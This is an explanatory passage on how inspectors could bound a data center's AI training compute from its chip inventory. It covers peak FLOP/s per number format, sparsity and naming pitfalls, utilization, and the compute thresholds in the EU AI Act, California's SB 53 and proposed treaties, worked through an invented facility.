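# Estimating a data center's maximum training compute from its inventory of AI chips

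## What inspectors count and why it limits a training run

A data center's maximum training compute is the most arithmetic its AI chips could perform in training an AI model over a given period. Inspectors can estimate it from an inventory of the chips, their specifications, and how long they have been in place. Researchers have proposed using such estimates to check compliance with limits on the scale of AI training. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors track declared nuclear material through a country's facilities.

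The proposals are designed for roughly the following situation. Two states have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. One suspects the other of training such a model in a particular building and uses its right to send inspectors at short notice. The inspectors have a few hours to a few days on site. The operator will not hand over the model, its code or its training data, which are trade secrets or even state secrets. But the inspectors can walk the floor, open cabinets, read labels and ask for the inventory records. They have to judge from this evidence whether the building could have produced the forbidden model, or could do so in the coming months.

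No states have signed an agreement of this kind, though the inspections would be routine work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a version of these inspections for enforcing US export controls. Inspectors compare the number of chips and their serial numbers with what the operator reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. They read serial numbers off a random sample of chips and check the inventory of each rack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors see the data center only on the day they visit, while a large training run takes weeks or months.

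### Chips, servers, racks and runs

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for the matrix arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known; Google makes TPUs and Huawei makes the Ascend series. Accelerators sit in servers, which are computers that also contain ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A server built around Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, usually holds eight of them. Servers are mounted in tall steel cabinets called racks. Some newer racks are designed as a single product, such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 Rubin GPUs wired together closely enough to work almost as one machine. An inspector who knows the standard layouts can get a first rough count of accelerators by multiplying the number of racks by the number of accelerators each one holds.

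A training run gives a model its abilities by repeatedly adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, so that its outputs fit the training data better. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the first paper to work out a system of chip inspections, describes the largest runs as using hundreds or thousands of accelerators at once for weeks or months and making thousands or millions of these updates. The chips have to exchange results throughout the run, so they need fast links to each other. Shavit's system excludes gaming cards, which have slower links. A run on this scale therefore needs a large number of expensive, specialized chips in one place or a few places, and inspectors can count them.

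The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip-days would be easier to collect, but the amount of work in a chip-day depends on the chip. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, notes that 20 GPU-days today contain more FLOP than 20 GPU-days did ten years ago. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. Epoch AI counts this as two FLOP because chip makers' specifications usually do, and counting it as one would put estimates off by a factor of two. The unit for a chip's speed is FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

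Lawmakers and treaty drafters use FLOP because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But algorithms and training data improve, so the same number of FLOP produces a better model each year, and a fixed limit gradually permits more capable models than its drafters intended.

### The formula

The estimate rests on one multiplication:

run size (FLOP) = number of chips × peak rate (FLOP/s per chip) × utilization × seconds

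The team gets the number of chips from the floor count and the inventory records. The peak rate is the highest speed in the maker's specification. It depends on the exact chip model and on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. The team has to identify the chip model during the visit, and can then look up its peak rate for each format. If a hall holds several kinds of chip, the team multiplies the number of each kind by its peak rate and adds the results.

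Utilization is the share of the chips' peak rate that a run turns into useful arithmetic. It is well below 1 in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. The team can't observe utilization by inspecting the hardware. It might find the value in the operator's logs, if it can get them and trusts them, and otherwise it has to assume one. The team also relies mostly on records for the running time, in seconds. Delivery notes, installation dates and electricity bills show the longest time the chips could have been running. To estimate future compute, the team chooses a period, such as the 90 days until its next visit.

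Incomplete utilization can leave a training run's compute well below what its chips could deliver at their peak rate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should estimate their own training compute, include a worked example of a small language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces the example. The guidelines put the run at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 has a peak rate of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP8, an 8-bit number format. Inspectors who knew only the chips and the hours would have used that rate to calculate 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the guidelines' figure.

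### What the chips could do and what they did

The examples from here on use an invented facility. Its operator declares one hall with 16,000 H100s and 100 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, which contain 7,200 Rubin GPUs. For a first calculation, we count only the H100s. Their combined peak rate is 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days.

This figure is the H100s' compute ceiling, the most FLOP that a set of chips could perform in the period at 100% utilization in the fastest number format usable for training. It does not depend on the operator's skill, so the chips cannot have exceeded it if the count, specification and period are right.

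No real run reaches the ceiling. The plausible run size is the largest run that a competent operator would be expected to achieve with the same chips in the same period. For large language models, Epoch AI suggested a utilization of 0.3, a rule of thumb from the years when Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, was the standard training chip. At that utilization, the 90-day figure drops to 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP. California's legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP lies between this figure and the ceiling, so readers can't tell whether "the facility's capacity" exceeds the threshold unless the team reporting it says which of the two it means.

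Neither figure measures what the operator ran. The operator may have used the H100s for those 90 days to answer users' questions with a finished model or to train fifty small models, or may have left them switched off. Shavit's paper notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, accordingly treat an unauthorized data center and an unauthorized training run as separate violations. An inspection can establish the size of a data center, but to find a forbidden run inside a permitted one, they think inspectors will probably also need chips that log their own activity.

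Legal definitions widen the gap between what a data center can compute and what counts toward a threshold, because a threshold applies to the compute behind a single model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it later discarded. It may exclude testing of the finished model, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs were used to train the smaller one. A data center could therefore use half its annual compute on failed experiments without adding to any model's legal total. Developers' estimates should be accurate to within 30% under the guidelines, which they can achieve with their logs. For an inspection team without logs, the ceiling is at least three times the plausible size of a run, even before accounting for what the chips were used for.

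### Where the method comes from

The formula predates the idea of inspecting chips. OpenAI used it in *AI and Compute* (2018) to work out how much computation had gone into well-known AI systems, and Epoch AI later described the procedure in detail. Epoch AI also describes an alternative that counts operations from a model's architecture and the amount of training data, but inspectors who cannot see the model cannot use it. Epoch AI applies the formula to a known run, estimating its FLOP from the chips and training time that the developer has published. Inspectors start with the chips and do not know whether a run took place, so the formula gives them an upper limit instead of an estimate.

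In 2023, Shavit proposed a system that connects training compute to inspections and requires much more than counting chips. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips to see whether the snapshots match the records. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile them and understate the total. The rest of the system depends on this tracking, because inspecting a sample of declared chips can't reveal undeclared ones. Nuclear verification is again the model. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power plants can also enrich it for bombs if they run longer and in a different arrangement, but states still built a verification system around them.

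*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would gather AI chips into monitored facilities and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents anywhere else. (An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the same peak rate as one H100.) *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 and found that seven include on-site inspectors. The proposals agree much less about the number inspectors should check against.

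### Thresholds

Four of the eight proposals name a threshold. One is the treaty by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button" on computing power, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table lists them with the two laws most relevant to the example. The last column compares the hall's 16,000 H100s with each threshold, assuming the chips run at their full FP8 peak rate and leaving out the Rubin racks.

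| Law or proposal | Threshold | Consequence above it | The hall's H100s at peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with extra duties for the developer | Reach it in 3.7 days |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident-reporting duties | Reach it in 37 days |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Ban (monitoring from 10^22) | Reach it in 9 hours |
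| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Ban | Reach it in 3.7 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Ban (licensing from 10^25) | Reach it in a year |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^19 FLOP/s | Ban (licensing from 10^17) | Three times the limit |
| Aguirre | 10^20 FLOP/s | Ban (licensing from 10^18) | A third of the limit |

Both laws are in force. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Amendments that took effect a few days before the Commission gained that power gave extra time for other parts of the Act but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. *Article 51* of the Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technical progress makes that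 necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law's threshold covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The federal government is less supportive of this approach, and a Justice Department task force targets California's AI laws, among others (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety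 Overview*, 2026).

The EU and California both regulate developers and their models, and rely on developers to calculate the training compute. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order its recall and impose fines, but these powers don't include entering a data center to count chips. For an inspection team, the two legal thresholds are therefore only points of comparison. Only the treaty proposals would give a chip count legal force, and they differ by a factor of a thousand in the size of run they would ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the limit in their own treaty but far below the limit in Aguirre's.

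Limits on speed suit an inspection better than limits on run size because checking them requires only the chip count and peak rate, not utilization or the length of the run. The hall's H100s already exceed the limit that Miotti and colleagues propose. The hall also exceeds Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s only if the 7,200 GPUs in its Rubin racks average more than 9.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, a little under five times the rate of an H100.

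## Peak FLOP per second from chip models and counts

Whether the example hall exceeds Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s depends on which number format is used to rate its Rubin GPUs. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists a Rubin GPU's peak rate as 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, 17.5 × 10^15 in FP8, and 35 × 10^15 for training in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. The hall passes the limit if its Rubins average more than 9.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, so it is under the limit in BF16 and over it in FP8 and NVFP4.

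The calculation itself is a short sum over the chip models in the building:

facility rate (FLOP/s) = count of model A × peak rate of A + count of model B × peak rate of B + …

When the type and number of chips are known, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the capacity of large AI data centers multiplies the chip count by each chip's peak FLOP per second. Nvidia does the same calculation on its product page for the Rubin rack, which lists the FP8 rate of a data center with 40,000 Rubin GPUs as 700 exaFLOPS, or 40,000 times 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

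Most mistakes happen when looking up a chip's peak rate. Datasheets write FLOP per second as "FLOPS" with a prefix: tera for 10^12, peta for 10^15, exa for 10^18 or zetta for 10^21. They list integer rates as TOPS or POPS because integer operations are not floating-point operations. Some figures are for one chip, others for a board of eight or a rack of 72. For unfamiliar models, the team can use Epoch AI's hardware database, which covers more than 180 accelerators and draws mainly on makers' datasheets, though many of its fields are empty.

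### Peak rates of current chips

The table gives peak dense rates in units of 10^15 FLOP/s. Dense rates exclude the doubling for sparsity explained below. A dash means that the chip does not support the format or that its maker does not publish the figure.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | 4-bit | Maximum power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 700 |
| Nvidia H200 (SXM) | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 700 |
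| Nvidia B200, eight-GPU server | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia B200, GB200 rack | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Nvidia B300, eight-GPU server | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 1,100 |
| Nvidia B300, GB300 rack | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 1,400 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 1,800–2,300 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 1,400 |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2.3 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 2.5 | – |
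| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | – | – | – |

The B200 and B300 rates are Nvidia's totals divided by the number of GPUs. Nvidia lists the totals for eight-GPU boards on its HGX page and for whole racks on its GB200 and GB300 pages. The rates for the last four chips are their makers' published figures. Verda, a cloud provider, gives the power of the four B200 and B300 versions. For Rubin, Nvidia assumes 1,800 W per GPU in its performance comparisons, while AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* also lists a faster mode at about 2,300 W.

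The B200 and B300 each appear twice because Nvidia rates them higher in a rack than in an eight-GPU server. The rack versions draw more power, which lets them run at a higher clock speed. Verda's table lists the B200 at 4.5 × 10^15 in both configurations, which differs from Nvidia's rack figure by about a tenth. An estimate of maximum compute should use the higher figure.

Nvidia's June datasheet still labels the Rubin figures preliminary. The current product page lists memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second per GPU, down from 22, but the same FLOP/s as before. The team should note the date of the specification it used so that others can repeat the calculation.

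### Why one chip has several peak rates

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations it can complete per clock cycle multiplied by its clock speed. An H100 has 132 processing blocks, each of which can complete 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions of FP8 numbers per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, the chip's peak is 132 × 8,192 × 1.83 × 10^9, or 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The chip can't exceed this rate unless someone raises the clock speed, so the peak rate is an upper bound.

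In BF16 the same block completes half as many operations per cycle, because multiplying longer numbers takes more transistors and each number needs twice as much room in the chip's memory and wiring. The AI hosting company Baseten gives the usual rule that a chip's rate doubles each time the number of bits halves. The H100, the B200 and AMD's MI355X follow this rule.

On newer chips, halving the number of bits often doesn't double the rate, because designers decide how much of the chip to devote to each format. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. The B300 is three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in FP8, and Nvidia achieved part of this gain by nearly removing support for INT8, the 8-bit integer format. The INT8 rate of an eight-GPU board fell from 72 POPS with B200s to 3 POPS with B300s. Amazon's Trainium3 is no faster in 4-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit. A team therefore has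 to look up a chip's rate in each format and can't derive it from the rate in another.

Datasheets also list speeds that are irrelevant to AI training. Nvidia lists a Rubin GPU at 130 teraFLOPS in FP32, the 32-bit format that ordinary scientific programs use. The FP8 rate is 135 times higher, so someone who mistook the FP32 figure for the chip's general speed would estimate a data center full of Rubins at less than 1% of its real capacity.

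### Sparsity

Since 2020, Nvidia's data center chips have been able to skip some multiplications by zero. The developer has to arrange the model's weights so that at least two in every group of four are zero. The chip then multiplies by the weight matrix in half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, which doubles the advertised rate.

Epoch AI halves peak figures that assume sparsity because, to its knowledge, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers without it. The doubled figures also count multiplications that the chip skips. A chip running a sparse model performs no more arithmetic per second than one running a dense model, so a ceiling on FLOP performed can leave out the doubling even if the operator has found a way to train with sparsity.

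It can be hard to tell which of Nvidia's figures assume sparsity. The H100 product page lists 3,958 teraFLOPS in FP8, with an asterisk. Small print in the H100 datasheet explains that this rate is with sparsity and is half as high without it. For Rubin, Nvidia switched to dense rates (those without sparsity) in most rows. The HGX page mixes the two, listing FP8 rates of 140 petaFLOPS for a board of eight Rubins (dense) and 72 petaFLOPS for a board of eight B200s (sparse). The Rubin board is nearly four times as fast when both rates are dense, but a reader who skips the footnotes will conclude that it is only about twice as fast.

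Halving a sparse figure can understate the dense one. Nvidia lists 144 petaFLOPS sparse and 108 dense for the B300 board in 4-bit arithmetic. For a Rubin GPU, it lists 50 petaFLOPS for NVFP4 inference (running a finished model) and 35 for NVFP4 training. The inference figure is sparse and the training figure is dense, so halving the 50 would give 25, almost 30% too low.

Experienced technology journalists make these mistakes too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the B200 at 4.5 petaFLOPS in FP8 and the B300 at 10, which makes the newer chip look more than twice as fast, but the first figure is dense and the second is sparse. According to *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the B300 has the same FP8 and BF16 rates as the B200 and improves only in 4-bit arithmetic and memory. Inspectors should use the maker's own specification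 and read its footnotes.

### What the names count

Nvidia's product names don't always refer to single GPUs, so a team can have the right peak rate and still multiply it by the wrong number of chips. A GB200 is a "superchip" with one CPU and two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 rack has 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, a trade report of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" most often means 50,000 single B200 GPUs. Reading the phrase as 50,000 superchips would give 100,000 GPUs, and reading it as 50,000 racks would give 3.6 million.

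The Vera Rubin superchip also has two GPUs, and 35 petaFLOPS appears twice in Nvidia's table, once as the FP8 rate of a superchip and once as the NVFP4 rate of a single GPU. A team that multiplies 7,200 GPUs by the superchip's FP8 rate gets double the right answer. The team can catch this error by checking its result against the rack totals. Nvidia lists 1,260 petaFLOPS in FP8 for an NVL72 rack, so 100 racks (7,200 GPUs) should come to 1.26 × 10^20 FLOP/s, whether the team counts GPUs or superchips.

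For a time, Nvidia called the same rack NVL144. Each Rubin GPU is a package containing two large dies (single pieces of silicon). In March 2025, Nvidia announced that it would count dies instead of packages as GPUs from the Rubin generation on, so the rack's 72 GPUs became 144. By January 2026 it had gone back to NVL72, but orders and planning documents from the months in between may still say NVL144. If the inspectors assumed that each of the hall's 100 racks held 144 GPUs and applied the rate of a full GPU to each one, they would overestimate the hall's FP8 rate by 80%.

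"H100" covers several products. The SXM version is a module that shares a board, usually with seven others, and has a dense FP8 rate of 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The PCIe version is a card that plugs into an ordinary server slot and has a rate of 1.51 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If the hall's 16,000 H100s were PCIe cards, their combined rate would be about a quarter lower. A third version, the H100 NVL, is also a card. Nvidia listed it in an older datasheet as a pair of cards with 7,916 teraFLOPS in FP8, but now lists it as one card with 3,341 (both figures include sparsity). The "NVL" in this name has no number after it and doesn't refer to a rack.

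Mistaking one chip model for another does not always change the estimated maximum. For example, *Comparing NVIDIA Tensor Core GPUs*, a guide by the server vendor Exxact, lists the same peak rates for the H100 and H200, which differ in memory. These estimates all assume that the chips are labeled correctly.

### The example facility

The operator declares 16,000 H100 SXM modules and 7,200 Rubins. The H100 has no fast 4-bit format, so the last row uses FP8 for the H100s and NVFP4 for the Rubins. Rates are in units of 10^19 FLOP/s.

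| Format | 16,000 H100s | 7,200 Rubins | Total | Rubins' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 65% |
| FP8 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 80% |
| NVFP4 on Rubins, FP8 on H100s | 3.2 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 89% |

The totals are about 4.5 × 10^19, 1.6 × 10^20 and 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so the highest is more than six times the lowest. The calculation of the compute ceiling should start from the last row if a competent operator could train in NVFP4, and from the FP8 row if not.

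Fewer than a third of the hall's chips are Rubins, but they supply most of its peak FLOP per second in every format. In FP8, 25 of the 100 Rubin racks match all 16,000 H100s. Missing one Rubin rack therefore omits as much FP8 compute as missing 637 H100s, or about 80 eight-GPU servers. Inspectors with only a few hours on site should count the Rubin racks first and account for every GPU slot in them. A rough count of the H100s is enough, since missing 800 of them would lower the FP8 total by only 1%.

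An agreement that limits computing speed would have to name the number format, or else say that the highest listed training rate applies. In BF16, which gives the lowest rate, the hall has less than half the speed Aguirre would allow, but in the format with the highest rate it has almost three times that limit. The operator and the inspectors could therefore agree on which chips are in the building and still disagree about whether it is legal. The choice of format doesn't matter for the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s proposed by Miotti and colleagues, because the hall exceeds it even in BF16.

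### H100-equivalents

Reports on AI capacity often measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing the stock's total dense FP8 rate by the rate of one H100. By this measure, the example hall has 79,700 H100-equivalents, including 63,700 from the Rubins.

Converting chips to H100-equivalents accounts for differences in computing power that a plain count misses. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview of the group's hardware research, estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs by the chip company Broadcom rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, but that their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the mix shifted toward more powerful models. The average chip shipped in the third quarter was therefore equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

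A chip's value in H100-equivalents depends on the number format used for the comparison. One Rubin is worth 4.0 H100s in BF16, 8.8 in FP8, and 17.7 if each chip uses its fastest training format, which is NVFP4 for the Rubin and FP8 for the H100. The whole hall comes to 45,100 H100-equivalents in BF16, 79,700 in FP8, and 143,000 in each chip's fastest format. The choice of format would affect what is legal under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, which forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A person could keep three Rubins at home if the chips are compared in BF16, one if they are compared in FP8, and none if each is rated in its fastest format.

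A strict FP8 comparison doesn't work for chips that lack an FP8 mode, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C. The 910C is worth 0.8 of an H100 if both chips are rated in BF16, or 0.4 if its BF16 rate is compared with the H100's FP8 rate. Both figures are defensible, though the second is fairer if the H100's owner would train in FP8. A country with 100,000 of these chips would therefore have either 80,000 or 40,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the comparison used.

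INT8 is a poor substitute for the missing format, even though it also uses 8 bits, because Nvidia lists a Rubin GPU at only 0.25 × 10^15 INT8 operations per second, an eighth of the H100's rate. If a treaty limited "8-bit operations" and defined them as integer operations, Nvidia's newest training chip would count as a minor one. For an inspection report, it is better to list the chip models and counts with the rate in each format, and to give H100-equivalents only as a convenience, with the format stated.

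### Memory and network speed

Peak FLOP/s measures how fast a chip can calculate if it never has to wait for data. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an older series of posts, lists this assumption first among the shortcomings of hardware metrics. Real chips often do have to wait, so two chips with the same peak rate can differ greatly in how much computation they do in practice.

Epoch AI has recently stopped relying on FLOP/s to measure inference capacity. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s would suggest. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in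 a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

For an upper bound on training, the omission does no harm. Engineers describe the effect of memory with a "roofline" model, which Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends for judging how well a chip suits a task. In its simplest form:

achievable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP performed per byte fetched)

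An H100 can fetch 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second from memory, so it has to perform about 590 FLOP per byte to reach its FP8 peak. When a chip generates text for a single user, it fetches each one-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition, or about 2 FLOP per byte. That would limit the H100 to 0.3% of its peak rate, which is why operators serve many users at once and why memory matters so much for inference. Training processes thousands of words together and uses each weight many times. Multiplying two FP8 matrices with 8,192 rows and columns takes about 5,500 FLOP per byte if each matrix crosses the memory link only once, far more than the 590 needed to reach the peak.

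In the formula, the achievable rate can't exceed the peak, and slow memory or a slow network can reduce it. A team that ignores both will therefore overestimate what the chips can do, so if its estimate is below a treaty's limit, it can safely conclude that the data center complies.

The ceiling overstates real capacity more for some chips than for others. The H100 and H200 have the same peak rate, but the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and fetches 3.35 terabytes per second, while the H200 has 141 gigabytes and fetches 4.8 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The H200 will therefore come closer to the peak in any work limited by memory. A Rubin must perform about 910 FLOP for each byte it fetches from memory to reach its FP8 peak, and twice that to reach its NVFP4 peak. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed had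 doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth only every 4.1. If that continues, peak rates will become harder to reach, and ceilings will overstate real capacity by more each year.

This weakens the ceiling as a basis for comparing countries. Two countries with equal ceilings may have different capacities for running models, and the one with better memory and networks will also get more training out of its chips. Even within a single hall, chips whose rates are added together may not work well together. The example's H100s have a ninth of the Rubins' FP8 speed, so a training run using both would have to divide the work very unevenly to keep the Rubins from sitting idle.

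## From FLOP per second to the size of a training run

At its FP8 peak, the example hall performs 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second. To get from this rate to the size of a run, inspectors can use the formula that the European Commission gives developers in the annex to its guidelines. It is the same multiplication as before, written in symbols:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate per chip and U the average utilization. If a run uses several kinds of chip, H is the average of their peak rates, weighted by the number of each kind. For the hall's 16,000 H100s and 7,200 Rubins, the average FP8 rate is 6.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

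In a hall with more than one type of chip, average utilization should be weighted by each chip's peak rate. Suppose the Rubins run at 40% for 90 days while the H100s are idle. The Rubins perform 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and the weighted average utilization across all 23,200 chips is 32%. A simple average is 12%, which gives a run of only 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, because it counts all chips equally even though each Rubin has almost nine times the peak rate of an H100.

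The formula also explains the fourfold gap in the Commission's example of a small model that took 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission used the BF16 peak rate and assumed 50% utilization. Calculating the ceiling with the FP8 peak rate and 100% utilization doubles both numbers.

### Utilization

Engineers call this quantity "model FLOPs utilization", or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as:

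utilization = tokens per second × FLOP required per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

A token is a word or part of a word. The peak rate is for the number format in use. The required FLOP depend on the model's design. To process one token, a language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. According to Epoch AI, working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as that, which brings the total to about 6 FLOP per weight per token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, so only those active weights count.

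Operators often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. MFU excludes this repeated work, and the Commission does not count it toward training compute either. If an operator repeats the whole first pass through the model, the chips perform 8 FLOP for every 6 that count, so MFU can't exceed 75% even if the chips never wait for data.

Monitoring software usually defines "GPU utilization" as the share of time in which the chip was running any program. This figure can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip that is waiting for data from memory still counts as busy. An inspector who reads 98% off the operator's dashboard learns that the chips were in use, but not how many FLOP they performed. Profilers try to count a program's operations, but Epoch AI found that they can be very inaccurate and that they ignore some operations.

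Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 2024 at an MFU of 38–43% on clusters of H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Some newer runs have had lower MFUs. The AI company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 GB300 GPUs and reports 21% for steady operation in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text.) *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21% for a smaller model trained on up to 512 GPUs. A few chips are easier to keep busy than thousands. For example, *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports about 50% on four H100s for the middle sizes of a family of Romanian language models.

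| Run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Clusters of H100s | 38–43% |
| Neurograf v1, middle sizes | 4 H100s | 48–52% |
| EngGPT2, main phase | Up to 512 GPUs | 21% (peak 31%) |
| EngGPT2, mid-training | 64 GPUs | 8% |
| Beam, pretraining | 6,144 GB300 GPUs | 21% steady, 18% average |
| Beam, mid-training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens | GB300 GPUs | 13.7% |
| Beam, mid-training on texts of up to 512,000 tokens | GB300 GPUs | 7.7% |

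Beam's low utilization figures are probably due to its design, which uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token, so the chips have to move a lot of data for each calculation. The figures also depend on the peak rate in the denominator. Reflection divides by 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, but Nvidia lists 2.5 × 10^15 for the same GPU in a GB300 rack, which would lower 21% to 19%. A team that takes utilization from one source and the peak rate from another has to check that both refer to the same number format and chip version.

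The calculations for the example hall use 40% utilization for the plausible run size. This is close to Meta's result and about twice Reflection's, so it is a level that only a very capable operator would reach. It is more optimistic for FP8 and NVFP4 than for BF16, because chips that calculate faster are idle for more of the time.

### Failures and restarts

MFU describes a run while it is making progress, but large runs often stop. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours when Meta trained large models on 16,000 GPUs. After a failure, the operator has to find the faulty machine, restart the job and repeat any work done since the last saved copy of the model.

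Reflection recorded 103 recoveries in the 21.9 days of Beam's pretraining, or about one every five hours. Half of the time, the run resumed within ten minutes, but it took about another 50 minutes to return to 95% of its normal speed. Only 77% of the pretraining time went into steps that contributed to the final model, partly because Reflection chose to use the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. After a round of fixes, the productive share rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps. Wan and colleagues report up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance.

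Beam is a good test of the formula, because Reflection published enough to calculate its size in two ways. With the average MFU of 18% and the productive share of 77%, the hardware figures give:

6,144 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.18 × 0.77 × 1.89 million seconds = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's design gives 6 × 23.4 billion weights × 23.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two results differ by less than 10%, within the 30% error margin the Commission allows developers.

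An inspector with only the chip count would have greatly overestimated the size of Reflection's training run. The run used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each of 96 racks, which held 6,912 GPUs in total. At Nvidia's 4-bit peak rate, those 6,912 GPUs could perform at most 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP in 21.9 days, almost 60 times the size of the run. The largest single cause of the gap is the number format, because Reflection trained mainly in BF16 and the GPU's 4-bit peak is six times its BF16 peak.

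### Which number format to assume

Operators currently train models in all three number formats relevant to the hall. Beam was trained in BF16, Epoch AI believes most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia pretrains its Nemotron models in NVFP4.

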